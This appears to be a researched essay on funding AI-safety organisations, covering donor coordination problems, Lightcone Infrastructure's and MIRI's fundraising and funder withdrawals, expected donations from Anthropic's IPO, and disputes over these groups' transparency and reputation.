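Erin gains more by waiting if she knows that Frank will give, but she should pay the whole million herself if she knows he won't. Each therefore wants to seem less keen than the other. When neither can tell what the other will do, the game has an equilibrium in which each gives with probability one half, because giving and waiting then bring the same average gain of 0.75. There is then a one-in-four chance that both wait and the group gets nothing, although either would have paid the full cost to prevent this.

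The problem gets worse if they value the work less. Suppose it is worth only $800,000 to each. Splitting the $1 million cost would still leave each $300,000 better off, but neither would pay it all alone. Each does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so without an agreement the group gets nothing.

One remedy is for Erin to announce that she will pay a fixed share, such as half, and no more. Frank can then get the project funded by giving $500,000, which is a good deal for him in both versions of the example. But Frank would have preferred to announce first that he would pay only a fifth. And if no donor like Frank exists, Erin's rule leaves a group she values highly with half its budget.

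Erin can instead offer to match Frank's money dollar for dollar, up to $500,000. This works only if she would withhold her half when Frank gives nothing. In the $800,000 version she would, because paying for everything herself would leave her worse off. In the $1.5 million version she would rather pay the full cost than see the project fail, and if Frank knows that, he can ignore her offer. A match is therefore most believable when the pledger doesn't value the charity's work enough to fund it alone.

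Erin could instead give last and fill whatever gap remains, so that she doesn't pay for something others would have covered. But if Frank has the same plan, they both wait while the group lives on its reserves. Giving last also means that each dollar from an earlier donor reduces Erin's gift by a dollar, which is the negative matching rate that Kaufman described. A small donor who waits until the foundations have announced their grants does less harm, because the foundations can no longer cut those grants in response.

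### How Lightcone lost its large funders

Lightcone expanded when several large funders were competing to support this kind of work. In September 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $4.5 million in grants to it over two years. The FTX Future Fund, funded by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also supported Lightcone and encouraged it to grow quickly, though it didn't pay directly for Lighthaven, the Berkeley campus. Lightcone bought the property for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it. Habryka hadn't planned for the campus to cover its costs.

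After FTX collapsed in November 2022, its bankruptcy estate sought to recover grants. Lightcone returned about half of the money it had received from the Future Fund, spent another 15% on legal fees and kept roughly 35%. Habryka says the defence took most of his energy in 2023. Tallinn and SFC, an organisation that helped develop SFF's grant software, provided $1.7 million towards the settlement, partly as an advance on future grants. Tallinn expects to pay only half of what SFF recommends for Lightcone until he has recovered $1.29 million, which would take $2.58 million in recommendations.

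This probably explains why Lightcone's December 2025 appeal advertised SFF's match at 12.5%, half the 25% rate in SFF's list. At that rate, a $1,000 gift would have brought Lightcone $125 in matching money instead of $250, though the other $125 may have reduced the advance.

SFF was also less able to help Lightcone than it looked. About half of its evaluators had typically had to recuse themselves from Lightcone's application because they were friends with its staff. Lightcone had never applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, because Habryka spent part of his time choosing grants for it.

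Open Philanthropy withdrew its support for Lightcone in two steps. After the 2022 grants, it recommended another $2.96 million over two years. Of this, $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The other $370,000 was an "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work, a final payment that gives an organisation time to find other supporters. Then in 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, decided to stop funding certain kinds of work, and LessWrong lost its support too.

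### Two accounts of the withdrawal

In its announcement, Good Ventures said it would leave a few areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking. It said it had added causes too quickly, and each one took up its leaders' time and energy. It stressed that it had made the decision itself, without Open Philanthropy's staff, and that this didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work. It hoped that other donors would take over and that the fields it left would eventually have more sources of money.

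Moskovitz gave fuller reasons in the discussion that followed on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that money wasn't his scarcest resource, and that grants also used up his energy, attention and political influence and caused him stress. The public held him responsible for them, whoever had chosen them. He and Tuna had made a grant in 2019 to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. Many people in the city then blamed them for backing Boudin, though Moskovitz hadn't voted for him. He had once proposed giving money to independent regranters to avoid this problem, but his team persuaded him that critics would still trace the grants back to him.

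He would accept such costs for causes he was sure about, but was less sure about others, such as funding the welfare of insects rather than chickens, cows or pigs. He also disliked finding out that he had paid for a platform for somebody he loathed, and thought the rationalists' norms of debate made room for fringe opinions.

Habryka argued in the same discussion that this amounted to a blacklist of a community. He wanted Open Philanthropy to judge Lightcone by whether its work reduced the danger from AI. Moskovitz replied that he didn't have time to assess everyone, had disagreed with the results of too many grants, and no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave the matter to its staff. Habryka also warned that the unusual projects Good Ventures was dropping had attracted other rich donors, including Tallinn, Buterin and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. He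 thought such people would take less interest in the field without those projects.

Despite the tone of their argument, Habryka and Moskovitz both wanted the field to have more funders. Habryka said Open Philanthropy had declined to fund his attempts to bring in new ones and had discouraged him from working on them. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear it and accepted much of the responsibility for the lost time. When FTX appeared, he had thought the field was finally getting other large donors.

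In Lightcone's appeal that winter, Habryka presented the withdrawal as a reason to give. He wrote that most of the Open Philanthropy staff who worked on AI safety still thought LessWrong well worth funding, but that they couldn't use Good Ventures' money for almost anything that involved building the rationality community. If so, Lightcone had a funding gap that these experts thought worth filling but could not fill, and a donor's gift would not simply let Open Philanthropy spend less.

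Some evidence beyond Habryka's word supports this. In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed people doing work it considered important, asked what had helped them, and estimated how much each organisation had spent per unit of influence on them. The estimate was $46 for LessWrong, $88 for 80,000 Hours and $273 for CFAR. Open Philanthropy also considered other factors, and the estimate predates Lighthaven. The statement by Good Ventures also implies that its exits were little indication of quality. But in his comments Moskovitz did judge the risks of association with the community, if not the usefulness of the website. The withdrawal is therefore a reason for caution for donors who share his worries, while for others it mainly means a larger funding gap.

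Habryka very roughly estimated that two-thirds of the funding Lightcone had in 2022 was gone, and that another sixth would in effect pay for work it had already done with FTX's money. Lightcone had cut its spending from about $8 million to $3 million a year. Buterin and McCaleb kept it running in 2023 with $1 million each.

Lightcone's public appeal of 2024–25 then raised just over $2.1 million, nearly as much as the $2.25 million a year that Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants had provided. More money came in later. In 2025 Lightcone spent $3.1 million more than it earned and received about that much in donations, so individuals had replaced Good Ventures as its funders, at least for a year.

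### MIRI's $12.9 million in the new year

A large donor can also give after a campaign has ended. In early 2026, the anonymous donor gave MIRI $2.9 million to complete its goal, and Moskovitz gave it $10 million. Someone who had given more than they could comfortably afford in December might reasonably ask whether their gift had still mattered.

If the anonymous donor would have filled any gap, the December gift only saved that donor money and left MIRI's total unchanged.

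The size of the offer fits this explanation, since MIRI's first count in January showed a gap of nearly $2.8 million. Gifts counted later added about $200,000, but MIRI still reports the anonymous gift as $2.9 million. The total therefore passed $6 million, so at least those later gifts seem to have been additional.

The campaign may also have attracted the anonymous donor, who could complete the goal only because MIRI had published one. Even then, the December donors helped to bring in the $2.9 million only if the number or size of their gifts persuaded the anonymous donor that MIRI deserved it. If the donor was instead responding to the gap between the amount raised and the goal, a smaller December total would have left a larger gap to fill.

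Moskovitz's gift is harder to explain as a response to the shortfall, because the earlier offer had already covered it. MIRI hasn't said why he gave. The campaign may have impressed him, or he may have decided for unrelated reasons. The order of events fits either explanation. To find out, someone would have to ask both donors what they would have given if the public had contributed $500,000 or $5 million.

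The two gifts changed what the December donations would pay for. With its reserves and the campaign's $3.4 million, MIRI could have operated on its planned budget until about August 2027. With the other $12.9 million, it could operate until the spring of 2029. A December donor who hoped to keep MIRI's staff employed in 2027 has instead paid for work in 2029, or for faster growth before then. MIRI plans to grow, and it expects to spend less time raising money in 2026 than it would have if it had been left with a shortfall.

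The December donors did not necessarily make a mistake. Suppose one of them had thought there was a 40% chance that another funder would fill the gap, and that this funder's other grants would do 80% as much good per dollar as MIRI. The gift was then worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92 of what it would have been worth with no such funder, which is a small loss. The loss would be much larger for someone who thinks that MIRI's work is far better than anything else the funder might support.

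The rescue may matter more to MIRI's next appeal. Its supporters have recently seen rich donors step in after a campaign missed its target, so they have a reason to wait before giving, and rich donors have just as much reason to wait for the public.

### Waiting for Anthropic's money

Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, went public on 19 November 2026. Many of its staff and founders have ties to effective altruism or worry about the dangers of AI, so safety groups hope to receive some of the money. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out how much Anthropic and its people might give, and when. The values below use different share prices because journalists estimated them on different days.

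| Source | Estimated value | When it could reach charities |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | Anthropic has announced no timetable |
| Shares that employees have pledged | $23 billion at about $95 | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match on employees' shares | $53 billion at about $95 | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Seven co-founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | $112 billion at $83 | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

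About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee, and one for each pledged by a newer employee, so a $100,000 gift from an early employee becomes $400,000. Most holders can't sell their shares during a lockup of up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, though it could end earlier, after the company reports its first-quarter results. KQED reports that many employees also can't give away most of their shares before spring. After that, the shares may sit in donor-advised funds, which don't have to pay out anything in a given year.

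The founders' pledges are the largest sum and the least certain. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients.

It is also unclear how much of this money will go to AI safety, but a very small share would be enough to change the field. At $95 a share, the employees' shares and the match are together worth about $76 billion. If 0.05% of that went to safety groups in one year, it would come to $38 million, more than SFF recommended across all causes in 2025.

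### The appeal as a bridge

Because of the delay, organisations can now argue to the public that they need only enough money to survive until the Anthropic donors can give. Lightcone mentioned in its December 2025 appeal that Anthropic's staff might make large donations. One reader replied that it would be sad to let Lightcone die "just before the cavalry arrives", and asked how likely it was that a few rich employees would then cover most of its needs. If they wouldn't, the reader wanted people to start planning another forum that Coefficient Giving would be willing to fund.

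A bridging appeal asks donors to keep a group running until larger funding may arrive. Donors are right to ask how likely that funding is, but it adds less to the value of their gift than it may seem to. Suppose a group will close unless it raises $800,000 to last until next summer, and there is a 50% chance that Anthropic employees will then give it $2 million a year for three years. If the group closes, the employees will give that $6 million to somebody else. If the group would use the money 20% better than the alternative, the bridge adds 50% of $1.2 million, or $600,000, on top of the good that the $800,000 does by itself. That is still a strong case for giving, though much weaker than a fundraiser might make by saying that $800,000 secures an expected $3 million. The case is stronger if a new team would take years to learn what the old one knew.

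If safety groups are about to have far more to spend, a dollar given now probably does more good than one given in 2028, because they will fund the best projects first and weaker ones later. This applies even to a group in no danger of closing.

Existing funders can follow the same reasoning. Berger said in July that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster in response to the expected wealth. A group with good prospects might therefore get bridge funding from a foundation or borrow the money, as Lightcone in effect did from Tallinn to settle with FTX's estate. Members of the public have reason to ask why if foundations and lenders who have studied the group all refuse.

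### Taking money from the people you criticise

The main objection to relying on Anthropic's money is the conflict of interest. MIRI wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. If they did, Anthropic's shares would probably lose much of their value, and its shareholders would have less to give to MIRI or anyone else. A group that tests Anthropic's models faces a milder form of the same problem whenever it decides how bluntly to report a failure.

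Donors' preferences can make people more cautious even without any threat. In the 2024 discussion, Habryka told Moskovitz that people at Open Philanthropy had become more cautious about what they supported because of his preferences. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect, said he hadn't intended it, and offered to reduce it if he could. Applicants who guess what a donor dislikes can become cautious in the same way.

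Some approaches may also get more of the money than others. Habryka complained in the same exchange that the safety work at Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to consider only methods compatible with building more powerful systems as fast as possible. If employees give to the kind of research they do at work, groups that want to stop the race will get less.

However, thousands of Anthropic employees will each decide for themselves, and some took the job because they were afraid of what AI might do. Moskovitz and Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to a spokesperson cited by KQED. That addresses the suspicion that they might fund safety work to get richer, but the amount available for grants is still tied to Anthropic's share price, because the non-profit has more to give when the shares rise.

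A rule like GiveWell's, which limits how much of its operating budget can come from one source, wouldn't protect a group's independence from the AI industry, because fifty employees of one company count as fifty sources. The group would need to limit money from the whole industry and find enough other donors to make up the difference.

A commenter on Chen's questions about grantmaking saw an advantage in safety funding being tied to the fortunes of AI companies. If those companies crashed, safety groups would lose much of their funding, but they might also need it less, because dangerous systems would be further away. A boom in AI would bring in money when the work was most urgent. This offers some reassurance to the field as a whole, but a small group would still have to pay its staff during a crash.

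### How Lightcone Commons divides the bill

Lightcone now also runs a system meant to stop large donors from waiting for each other (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Each funder ranks the projects it would support and states how much it would give to each before moving to the next. It can also include an evaluator in the ranking and delegate part of its money to that person. Funders split costs in proportion to their budgets, but only up to the amount they are both willing to give. Suppose one funder has $3 million to give in the round and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $1 million and would give it up to $150,000. The first funder pays $75,000 of the first $100,000 and the second pays $25,000. The second then pays the remaining $50,000 alone, bringing its total to $75,000.

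Erin and Frank have equal budgets, so each would pay $500,000 toward their $1 million project. The rule fixes their shares, so they don't have to compete to announce the smaller one. But it divides the cost only among people who say they want the project. If Frank leaves it off his list, Erin would pay the full $1 million. He can also lower his share of every project by bringing less money to the round and giving the rest elsewhere.

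The platform makes such tactics riskier by letting others respond to them. When one funder changes its list or budget, the others can change theirs too, and the round closes only when everyone approves the result. If a funder hides an interest in a project, Erin may therefore cut her contribution. Funders have two months to pay after locking in their choices, and the platform permanently excludes anyone who doesn't.

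Another rule encourages people to fund projects early. A funder can give trusted individuals a budget for urgent grants between rounds. If one of them gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $50,000, $10,000 of that award goes back into the person's budget and the project gets the other $40,000. The early grant therefore costs the grantor nothing if the other funders later agree that the project was worth supporting. If they don't, the grantor's budget isn't refilled, so grantors have an incentive to pick projects that others will like.

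Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The tentative list of funders was:

| Funder | Expected contribution |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10M, if others gave $10M |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5M |
| Two anonymous donors | At least $5M together |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2M |
| ARM Fund, which supports work on AI risk | About $2M |
| Two other individuals | About $0.3M together |

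Tallinn's condition made Moskovitz's contribution unusually important. The other funders on the list, including Moskovitz, were expected to contribute about $14.3 million. Without him, they would have contributed $9.3 million, which was too little to release Tallinn's $10 million. No other funder on the list was large enough for their withdrawal to have had that effect. Moskovitz's money was therefore central to Lightcone's plans two years after Good Ventures stopped supporting Lightcone, although it was meant for the projects that applied and not for Lightcone itself.

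Applications closed on 23 August, and Lightcone Commons has since announced that the funders have decided the first round's grants. Habryka had expected most of the money to go to reducing AI risk, because most of the funders had supported that before. But the platform doesn't restrict the subject, and Tallinn's earlier grants include research on longevity and a campaign for the legal rights of rivers. Companies and individuals could apply as well as charities.

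The evaluators for the round included Habryka, Yudkowsky and Soares. Evaluators earn 2% of the money that follows their recommendations. Habryka has acknowledged that building a system that could fund his own organisation, Lightcone, raises worries about corruption, and in 2023 he kept Lightcone from applying to a grant round it ran. On the new platform, funders can read almost all of the evaluations before they commit money, which gives them a chance to notice favouritism.

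Most people who answer a December appeal can't use the platform, because Habryka wants funders who are reasonably likely to give at least $50,000 in a round. But it may reduce how much Lightcone needs from them. At the full 3% fee, a $20 million round brings Lightcone $600,000, and four rounds a year would bring $2.4 million. Lightcone needed about $2 million in donations to keep going in 2026. Large funders get a discount and the platform costs money to run, so the fees would cover only part of the $2 million.

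## The public case and the organisation's reputation

Most people who answer a December appeal never see evaluations like those on Lightcone Commons. They have little information about the organisation beyond what it writes about itself.

An AI safety group can't count the catastrophes it prevents, whereas a charity that hands out mosquito nets can count the nets and use trials to estimate how many deaths they prevent. Suppose an AI safety group spends $3 million and lowers the chance that AI kills all eight billion people by one in 100,000. On average it has saved 80,000 lives, at less than $40 each. If the reduction was one in a billion, it has saved eight, at $375,000 each. Nobody could tell these cases apart from what happens afterwards, and the work might even have raised the risk.

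The value of some political campaigns is easier to estimate than that of AI safety work. Balsa's 2026 appeal, which Mowshowitz republished, quotes Dylan Matthews of Coefficient Giving on the shipping law that Balsa wants to change. Matthews calculated that a 1% chance of repealing it ten years early would justify spending $1.7 million. Balsa's chance of success is a guess, but economists can at least estimate what the law costs. With AI, donors have to guess the size of the danger as well as the group's effect on it.

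A fundraising post therefore has to rely on indirect evidence. Past work shows whether the staff finish things that other people use. Plans and a budget show what another donation would pay for, and endorsements let readers rely on someone who knows the field better. The post also has to explain why a donor should choose this group over others with the same aim. A reader who accepts all of this can still reasonably give nothing if they doubt that this kind of work makes AI safer.

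### Lightcone's case in 2024

Habryka's post for the 2024–25 campaign is one of the most detailed attempts. He wrote that he personally thought no organisation had been more cost-effective at reducing existential risk from AI in the previous five years. He expected this to stay true for the next five, though he couldn't claim it with great confidence. These are the main claims that Lightcone Infrastructure offered in support:

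| Claim | What readers could check | What they had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Activity on LessWrong had grown four- to fivefold since 2017 | Site statistics, including a fall after 2023 | Whether the discussion did any good |
| LessWrong's ideas had heavily influenced leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies | What some of those people had written or said | Whether Lightcone deserved the credit, and whether the influence made AI safer |
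| Lighthaven was worth about a third more to event organisers than they paid | The pricing formula and a calendar of events | Whether the events mattered |
| Lightcone's software had improved more than $100 million of grants by at least 20–30% | The grants | The size of the improvement |
| Lightcone needed about $3 million | An itemised budget | Whether the staff cost too much |

One reader worked out from the graphs that LessWrong had about 4,000 monthly users, guessed that half of them might pay, and concluded that Lightcone was asking each of those for $1,000. Habryka replied that the graphs were confusing because they showed monthly averages of weekly counts. The site had about 230,000 active users a month, of whom about 10,000 were logged in. At $2 million a year, that is about $9 for each active user, or $200 for each logged-in user.

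Another reader thought Lightcone should halve the salaries of its core staff. Habryka answered that it had already done so for the past six to eight months, and that he had given up his own pay and donated about $300,000. Lightcone's usual policy was to pay 70% of what a person could earn in industry.

Growth on LessWrong is worth less if the discussion would have happened elsewhere. One critic argued that the relaunched site had killed the comment sections of rationalist blogs and encouraged groupthink. Another participant checked the first claim against comment counts on Mowshowitz's blog. In early 2017, before the relaunch, 21 posts drew 284 comments. In 2020, a series of 17 posts drew 259 comments on the blog and another 349 on LessWrong. In this case at least, LessWrong seems to have added discussion without taking much away from the blog, but the counts don't show whether the comments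 got worse.

The estimate for Lighthaven is better grounded than most. Lightcone asked some organisers for the most they would pay, estimated its own extra cost of hosting them, and charged the amount halfway between. These organisers had no reason to exaggerate, because a higher answer raised their price. On average, an event that cost Lightcone $10,000 was worth $20,000 to its organiser, who paid $15,000. At the expected revenue of $2.8 million, organisers as a group would receive roughly $900,000 more in value than they paid. But Habryka expected the campus to break even in 2025, apart from the postponed interest, and in its next appeal Lightcone put the previous year's support for the campus at around $500,000.

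Other estimates of LessWrong's value vary too widely to be useful. Its 20 million page views a year would earn about $40,000 from advertising, but buying as many visits at $2 a click would cost $40 million.

The evidence for Lightcone's first place comes mainly from Open Philanthropy's surveys. In the 2020 survey, LessWrong came second to SPARC, a programme run mostly by volunteers. SPARC cost $9 per unit of influence, about a fifth as much as LessWrong, though that figure ignores the value of the volunteers' time. For the 2023 survey, Habryka divided the number of times people mentioned each project by a rough estimate of its spending. Lightcone got 6.8 mentions per million dollars and 80,000 Hours got 6.4.

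Open Philanthropy had rounded the mentions to the nearest five, and Lightcone's total adds two rounded numbers, 40 for LessWrong and 15 for its other work. With rounding alone, Lightcone's true score could be anywhere from 6.2 to 7.4, so it may not have been ahead. Anyone who named both LessWrong and Lightcone also counted twice. But Habryka left out 45 mentions of Yudkowsky's writing, much of which is on LessWrong. He called the exercise "an abuse of numbers" and thought the case for Lightcone being the very best was unstable.

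The surveys are also a poor guide to harm, because Open Philanthropy mostly invited people whose careers had gone in a direction it liked. Habryka thinks the wider community's bad effects may be about as large as its good ones, partly because people who worry about AI have also helped to build it. Lightcone's overall effect therefore depends heavily on how much harm it caused or prevented, which traffic figures don't measure. If the field has done 100 units of good and 100 of harm, and Lightcone caused a tenth of each, Lightcone has achieved nothing overall. If it caused a tenth of the good and prevented some of the harm, as Habryka believes, it has done very well.

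An Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had worked on earlier grants to Lightcone gave a more cautious endorsement in the comments. They felt no personal debt to LessWrong, but thought it had been strongly positive for AI safety and that sympathetic readers could reasonably rank Lightcone among their best options. However, users write most of a forum's content, so extra money may add little. The grantmaker guessed that LessWrong's returns diminish perhaps three to ten times as steeply as those of many other grantees, a number they called "very made-up".

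When a reader raised a similar doubt, Habryka replied that the old LessWrong had kept its moderators and servers but stopped developing the site, and that it had missed the move to mobile phones and faded. He expected the current site to die within three or four years if development slowed a lot. This made the reader more optimistic. On this evidence, Lightcone was a plausible choice for a donor who liked its work, but the claim that nobody had done better is Habryka's opinion.

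Many donors who announced their gifts in the comments didn't mention the cost-effectiveness estimates. They gave because LessWrong had changed their careers, or because Lighthaven had helped them when they were lonely or needed somewhere to stay. One person gave $500 and would have given more, but thought most of the money would go to Lighthaven. Habryka pointed out that the budget showed the opposite.

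### Holden Karnofsky's critique

The best-known outside assessment of an AI safety group came from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell. In 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and opportunities, but that the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) didn't seem a strong choice for donors. He explained why in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012).

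The Institute hoped to work out how to give a superhuman AI goals that were good for humanity. Karnofsky thought that even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the argument, switching on such a system would end in disaster more than 90% of the time. Complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first and learn from the mistakes. He wanted AI to work like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driver to decide. He complained that the Institute simply assumed advanced AI would act by itself.

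Companies have since built AI agents on purpose, so the Institute's assumption has held up better than Karnofsky's alternative. But Karnofsky had also argued that people who rush to build agents for power or profit probably won't slow down to use anybody's theory of safe goals.

He also doubted the organisation, which had few impressive endorsements and had passed up chances to test its own abilities. Its staff seemed to spend more time on blog posts and rationality training than on safe AI. In 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, 22% of that year's budget.

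Supporters often told Karnofsky that the stakes justified a donation even if the chance of success was tiny. He rejected this argument, and noted that the Institute's leading figures did too. He suggested that donors who cared about existential risk could instead put money in a donor-advised fund with "existential risk" in its name and wait for a better recipient. He thought this would do more for the Institute's mission than donating to it, because it would give the Institute a reason to improve.

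Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, read a draft and largely agreed. He thought the complaints were either correct, especially about the Institute's past competence, or wrong but not yet answered clearly in writing. In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he said the Institute was going through "comprehensive changes". Karnofsky counted the admission in the Institute's favour. According to Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*, the critique became LessWrong's most-upvoted article ever, and the Institute's staff wrote two replies.

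Nobody seems to have measured whether Karnofsky's critique reduced donations to MIRI. It didn't permanently stop MIRI from getting funding, since Karnofsky later ran Open Philanthropy, whose money helped make 2017 a record year for MIRI.

### MIRI's two kinds of donors

In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most new research results private unless it had a specific reason to publish them. It feared that some results would help other people build dangerous AI sooner.

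MIRI's secrecy lost it at least one regular supporter. A donor who writes under the name Larks had reviewed the field's research every year since 2016 to help others decide where to give. In the 2019 review, Larks accepted that some safety research may have to be secret, and didn't want researchers to publish dangerous ideas just to get funding. But donors can't tell a group that is making secret progress from one that has produced nothing worth publishing, or that merely enjoys having secrets. Larks had given to MIRI for many years but stopped that year because of the lack of disclosure, adding that MIRI's budget was already quite large.

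Several other donors told MIRI that they disagreed with the policy or felt they lacked the information to compare MIRI with other groups. MIRI listed this as one possible reason for its disappointing 2019 campaign.

The argument resumed in 2025, when a reader of MIRI's appeal asked for a list of its projects over several years and what it had spent on them. For secret projects, the reader wanted at least the hours worked, the type of project and any results that MIRI could reveal. A MIRI staff member replied that it published no complete accounts of this kind because it wanted to stay free to try unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one. Secrecy, the staff member said, wasn't the reason. MIRI was therefore asking for money from "only one of the two kinds of donors", and the staff member said that people who preferred to pay for a specific, known product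 should send it less.

The reader pointed out that other flexible organisations, such as the research group Rethink Priorities, still have to explain to donors which projects worked and which failures were reasonable bets. The staff member then said that, in their personal opinion, MIRI's early theoretical research and its bestselling book had been great successes, and a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had led to essentially nothing. MIRI's internal estimates of its chances seemed accurate to the staff member, who couldn't offer comparisons to help outsiders judge future projects because MIRI planned to do things it had never tried.

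Donors can be willing to fund risky projects and still want to know how often they succeed. MIRI could publish each project's cost, expected chance of success and outcome, without describing the dangerous projects. If it had backed ten unrelated projects, each with a 20% chance of success, donors should expect about two to succeed. It would be a bad sign if none did, since that would happen by chance only 11% of the time. The staff member's examples don't allow this kind of check, because nobody outside MIRI knows how many other projects it tried.

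Secrecy and flexibility also suit large donors better than small ones, who are less likely to get a private explanation.

Other readers questioned MIRI's judgement about AI. One asked why its conclusions had hardly changed since the 2000s, even though companies now train neural networks instead of writing AI by hand. The staff member said the argument had never depended on the method, and training makes matters worse because nobody fully understands the result. A critic replied that a confident prediction of human extinction must depend on how real systems work. A donor to MIRI has to take a side on this, because MIRI's current work is largely to persuade people of that prediction.

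MIRI's donations had recovered strongly by 2025, so many people were willing to give without a full account. Any estimate of how much more MIRI would have raised by publishing one is a guess.

### Guides for donors

Larks's reviews compared each organisation's research with its budget and reserves. In the 2019 edition, Larks put the conclusions in a simple cipher so that readers could form their own opinions first. Larks disclosed having once been a summer fellow at MIRI, and declined to assess SFF and Open Philanthropy because of conflicts of interest. Larks planned to donate that year to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Long-Term Future Fund and two smaller groups. Larks also asked readers to say if the review had influenced their donations, but gave no estimate of how much money people had donated because of earlier editions.

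Mowshowitz has evaluated applications for SFF as well as writing his guides. This gives him unusual knowledge of the applicants, but it also means that SFF's grants and his public recommendations aren't independent evidence that a group is good. He also promotes Balsa and helps it raise money. Balsa usually raises about $100,000 a year and received $280,000 in 2025, but it doesn't say how much of that came from his readers.

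*Open Thread 413*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recommended Lightcone's campaign to readers. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, had given Lightcone $100,000 in 2023, which is good evidence that he believed in its work but also makes him more a supporter than a neutral judge. He hasn't published how many readers gave because of the recommendation.

### Warnings that an organisation may close

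Lightcone's warning in 2024 that it might close made some donors want to give more and others hesitate, as the comments on the post show. One person who gave $1,000 had planned to give less, but then imagined reading that Lighthaven and perhaps LessWrong were closing, and thought about how much they would regret not having helped. Another donor, who gave $500, feared that Lightcone would always be fundraising. They also expected some large funder to rescue it, so they wondered whether a small gift mattered.

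The warning was at least based on a sound budget, since the amount Lightcone needed from donations in 2025 was close to its forecast.

Warnings like this could also frighten off customers and staff. A conference organiser may hesitate to book a venue that might close, and an engineer may prefer a safer job. There is no sign that this happened to Lighthaven, where Habryka said demand for event slots exceeded supply. But donors may stop believing an organisation's warnings after it has survived several, even when the danger is real.

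### The dispute over donating to Lightcone

Mikhail Samin, a former donor to Lightcone, published *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure* (2025) about a month before its next campaign. He later edited the post and retitled it *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*.

Samin's most concrete complaint was about who could use Lighthaven. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had spoken at an event there, and Habryka had said that AI companies could rent it for recruiting, perhaps at a higher price. Samin thought that many donors had paid to support a place that protects humanity and would not have given to an ordinary conference venue. Habryka confirmed that Lightcone would host almost anything for enough money. He suggested that an AI company might pay three or four times the usual price, or more, and that one such event could cover much of Lightcone's costs for months.

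Habryka argued that a high enough price would leave the company worse off. A reader objected that no company would agree to pay more than it expected to gain. Suppose a company would pay at most $400,000 for an event that normally costs $100,000. If Lightcone charges $350,000, the company still comes out $50,000 ahead, and Lightcone gets $250,000 more than usual. A donor who looks only at consequences should ask whether the good Lightcone can do with the extra $250,000 outweighs the harm the company will do with its $50,000 gain. No price will satisfy a donor who thinks Lightcone should never help such companies.

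Samin also objected to how Habryka handles private information. He had told Habryka about another organisation's plans and afterwards asked him to use the information only to cooperate with that organisation. Habryka refused, saying that this was a much broader request than confidentiality, that he wouldn't have agreed to it in advance, and that he had treated the information as sensitive. The two disagree about what Samin asked for, and the other organisation is anonymous, so readers can't easily judge. Someone else who had been in conflict with Habryka wrote that Habryka took great care to act in good faith.

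Samin thought running LessWrong shouldn't take many hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Habryka answered that even a skeleton staff would cost at least $300,000. He also said many of Samin's claims were false and that Samin had given him only about three hours on a Saturday night to comment on a draft. Samin stood by the post and said he had found the arguments in Habryka's comments invalid.

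LessWrong's readers mostly took Habryka's side, or at least disliked the post, which had a score of −60 on an early version of the page. The score is weak evidence about the merits, since Lightcone runs the site and Habryka urged people to vote the post down. Lightcone did leave the post up. Samin later added that he was now banned from Lighthaven.

The only evidence that the dispute affected donations is Samin's report that some friends regretted their gifts or decided not to give. His description of donors' unhappiness about the rental policy was based on two people. Lightcone's next campaign seems to have raised less than the one before, though the figures are incomplete and no evidence connects the difference to Samin.

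### Effective altruism's reputation outside the movement

Reputation most clearly changed donations when Good Ventures stopped funding Lightcone, which lost far more money as a result than any critical blog post could have cost it. The effect of criticism from outside the movement is much harder to find.

Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, attacks the newly rich employees of Anthropic who sympathise with effective altruism. He thinks the movement encourages wealthy people to believe they know best where their money should go. His main cautionary example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of FTX. He also finds it alienating to put numbers on the value of lives, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did in 2010 when choosing between two health charities.

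Rich donors of every kind decide where their money goes, as Shultz acknowledges, and a donor who refuses to compare lives still has to choose one charity over another. But his complaint about power is harder to dismiss, especially when the money pays for political work. Shultz doesn't discuss particular grants for AI policy, but if he is right about how the movement looks to outsiders, politicians could dismiss a group's draft laws or opinion polls because of who paid for them. A long list of ordinary donors might help a little, unless most of them belong to the same movement.

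Some supporters share this worry. One, who gave Lightcone $10,000 anyway, thought the future might depend on whether powerful people take AI risk seriously, and that this might depend on whether they associate it with eminent professors or with "nerdy weirdos". If so, LessWrong could have done more harm than good by making the subject look eccentric. But the donor could also imagine that the site had helped to convince the professors.

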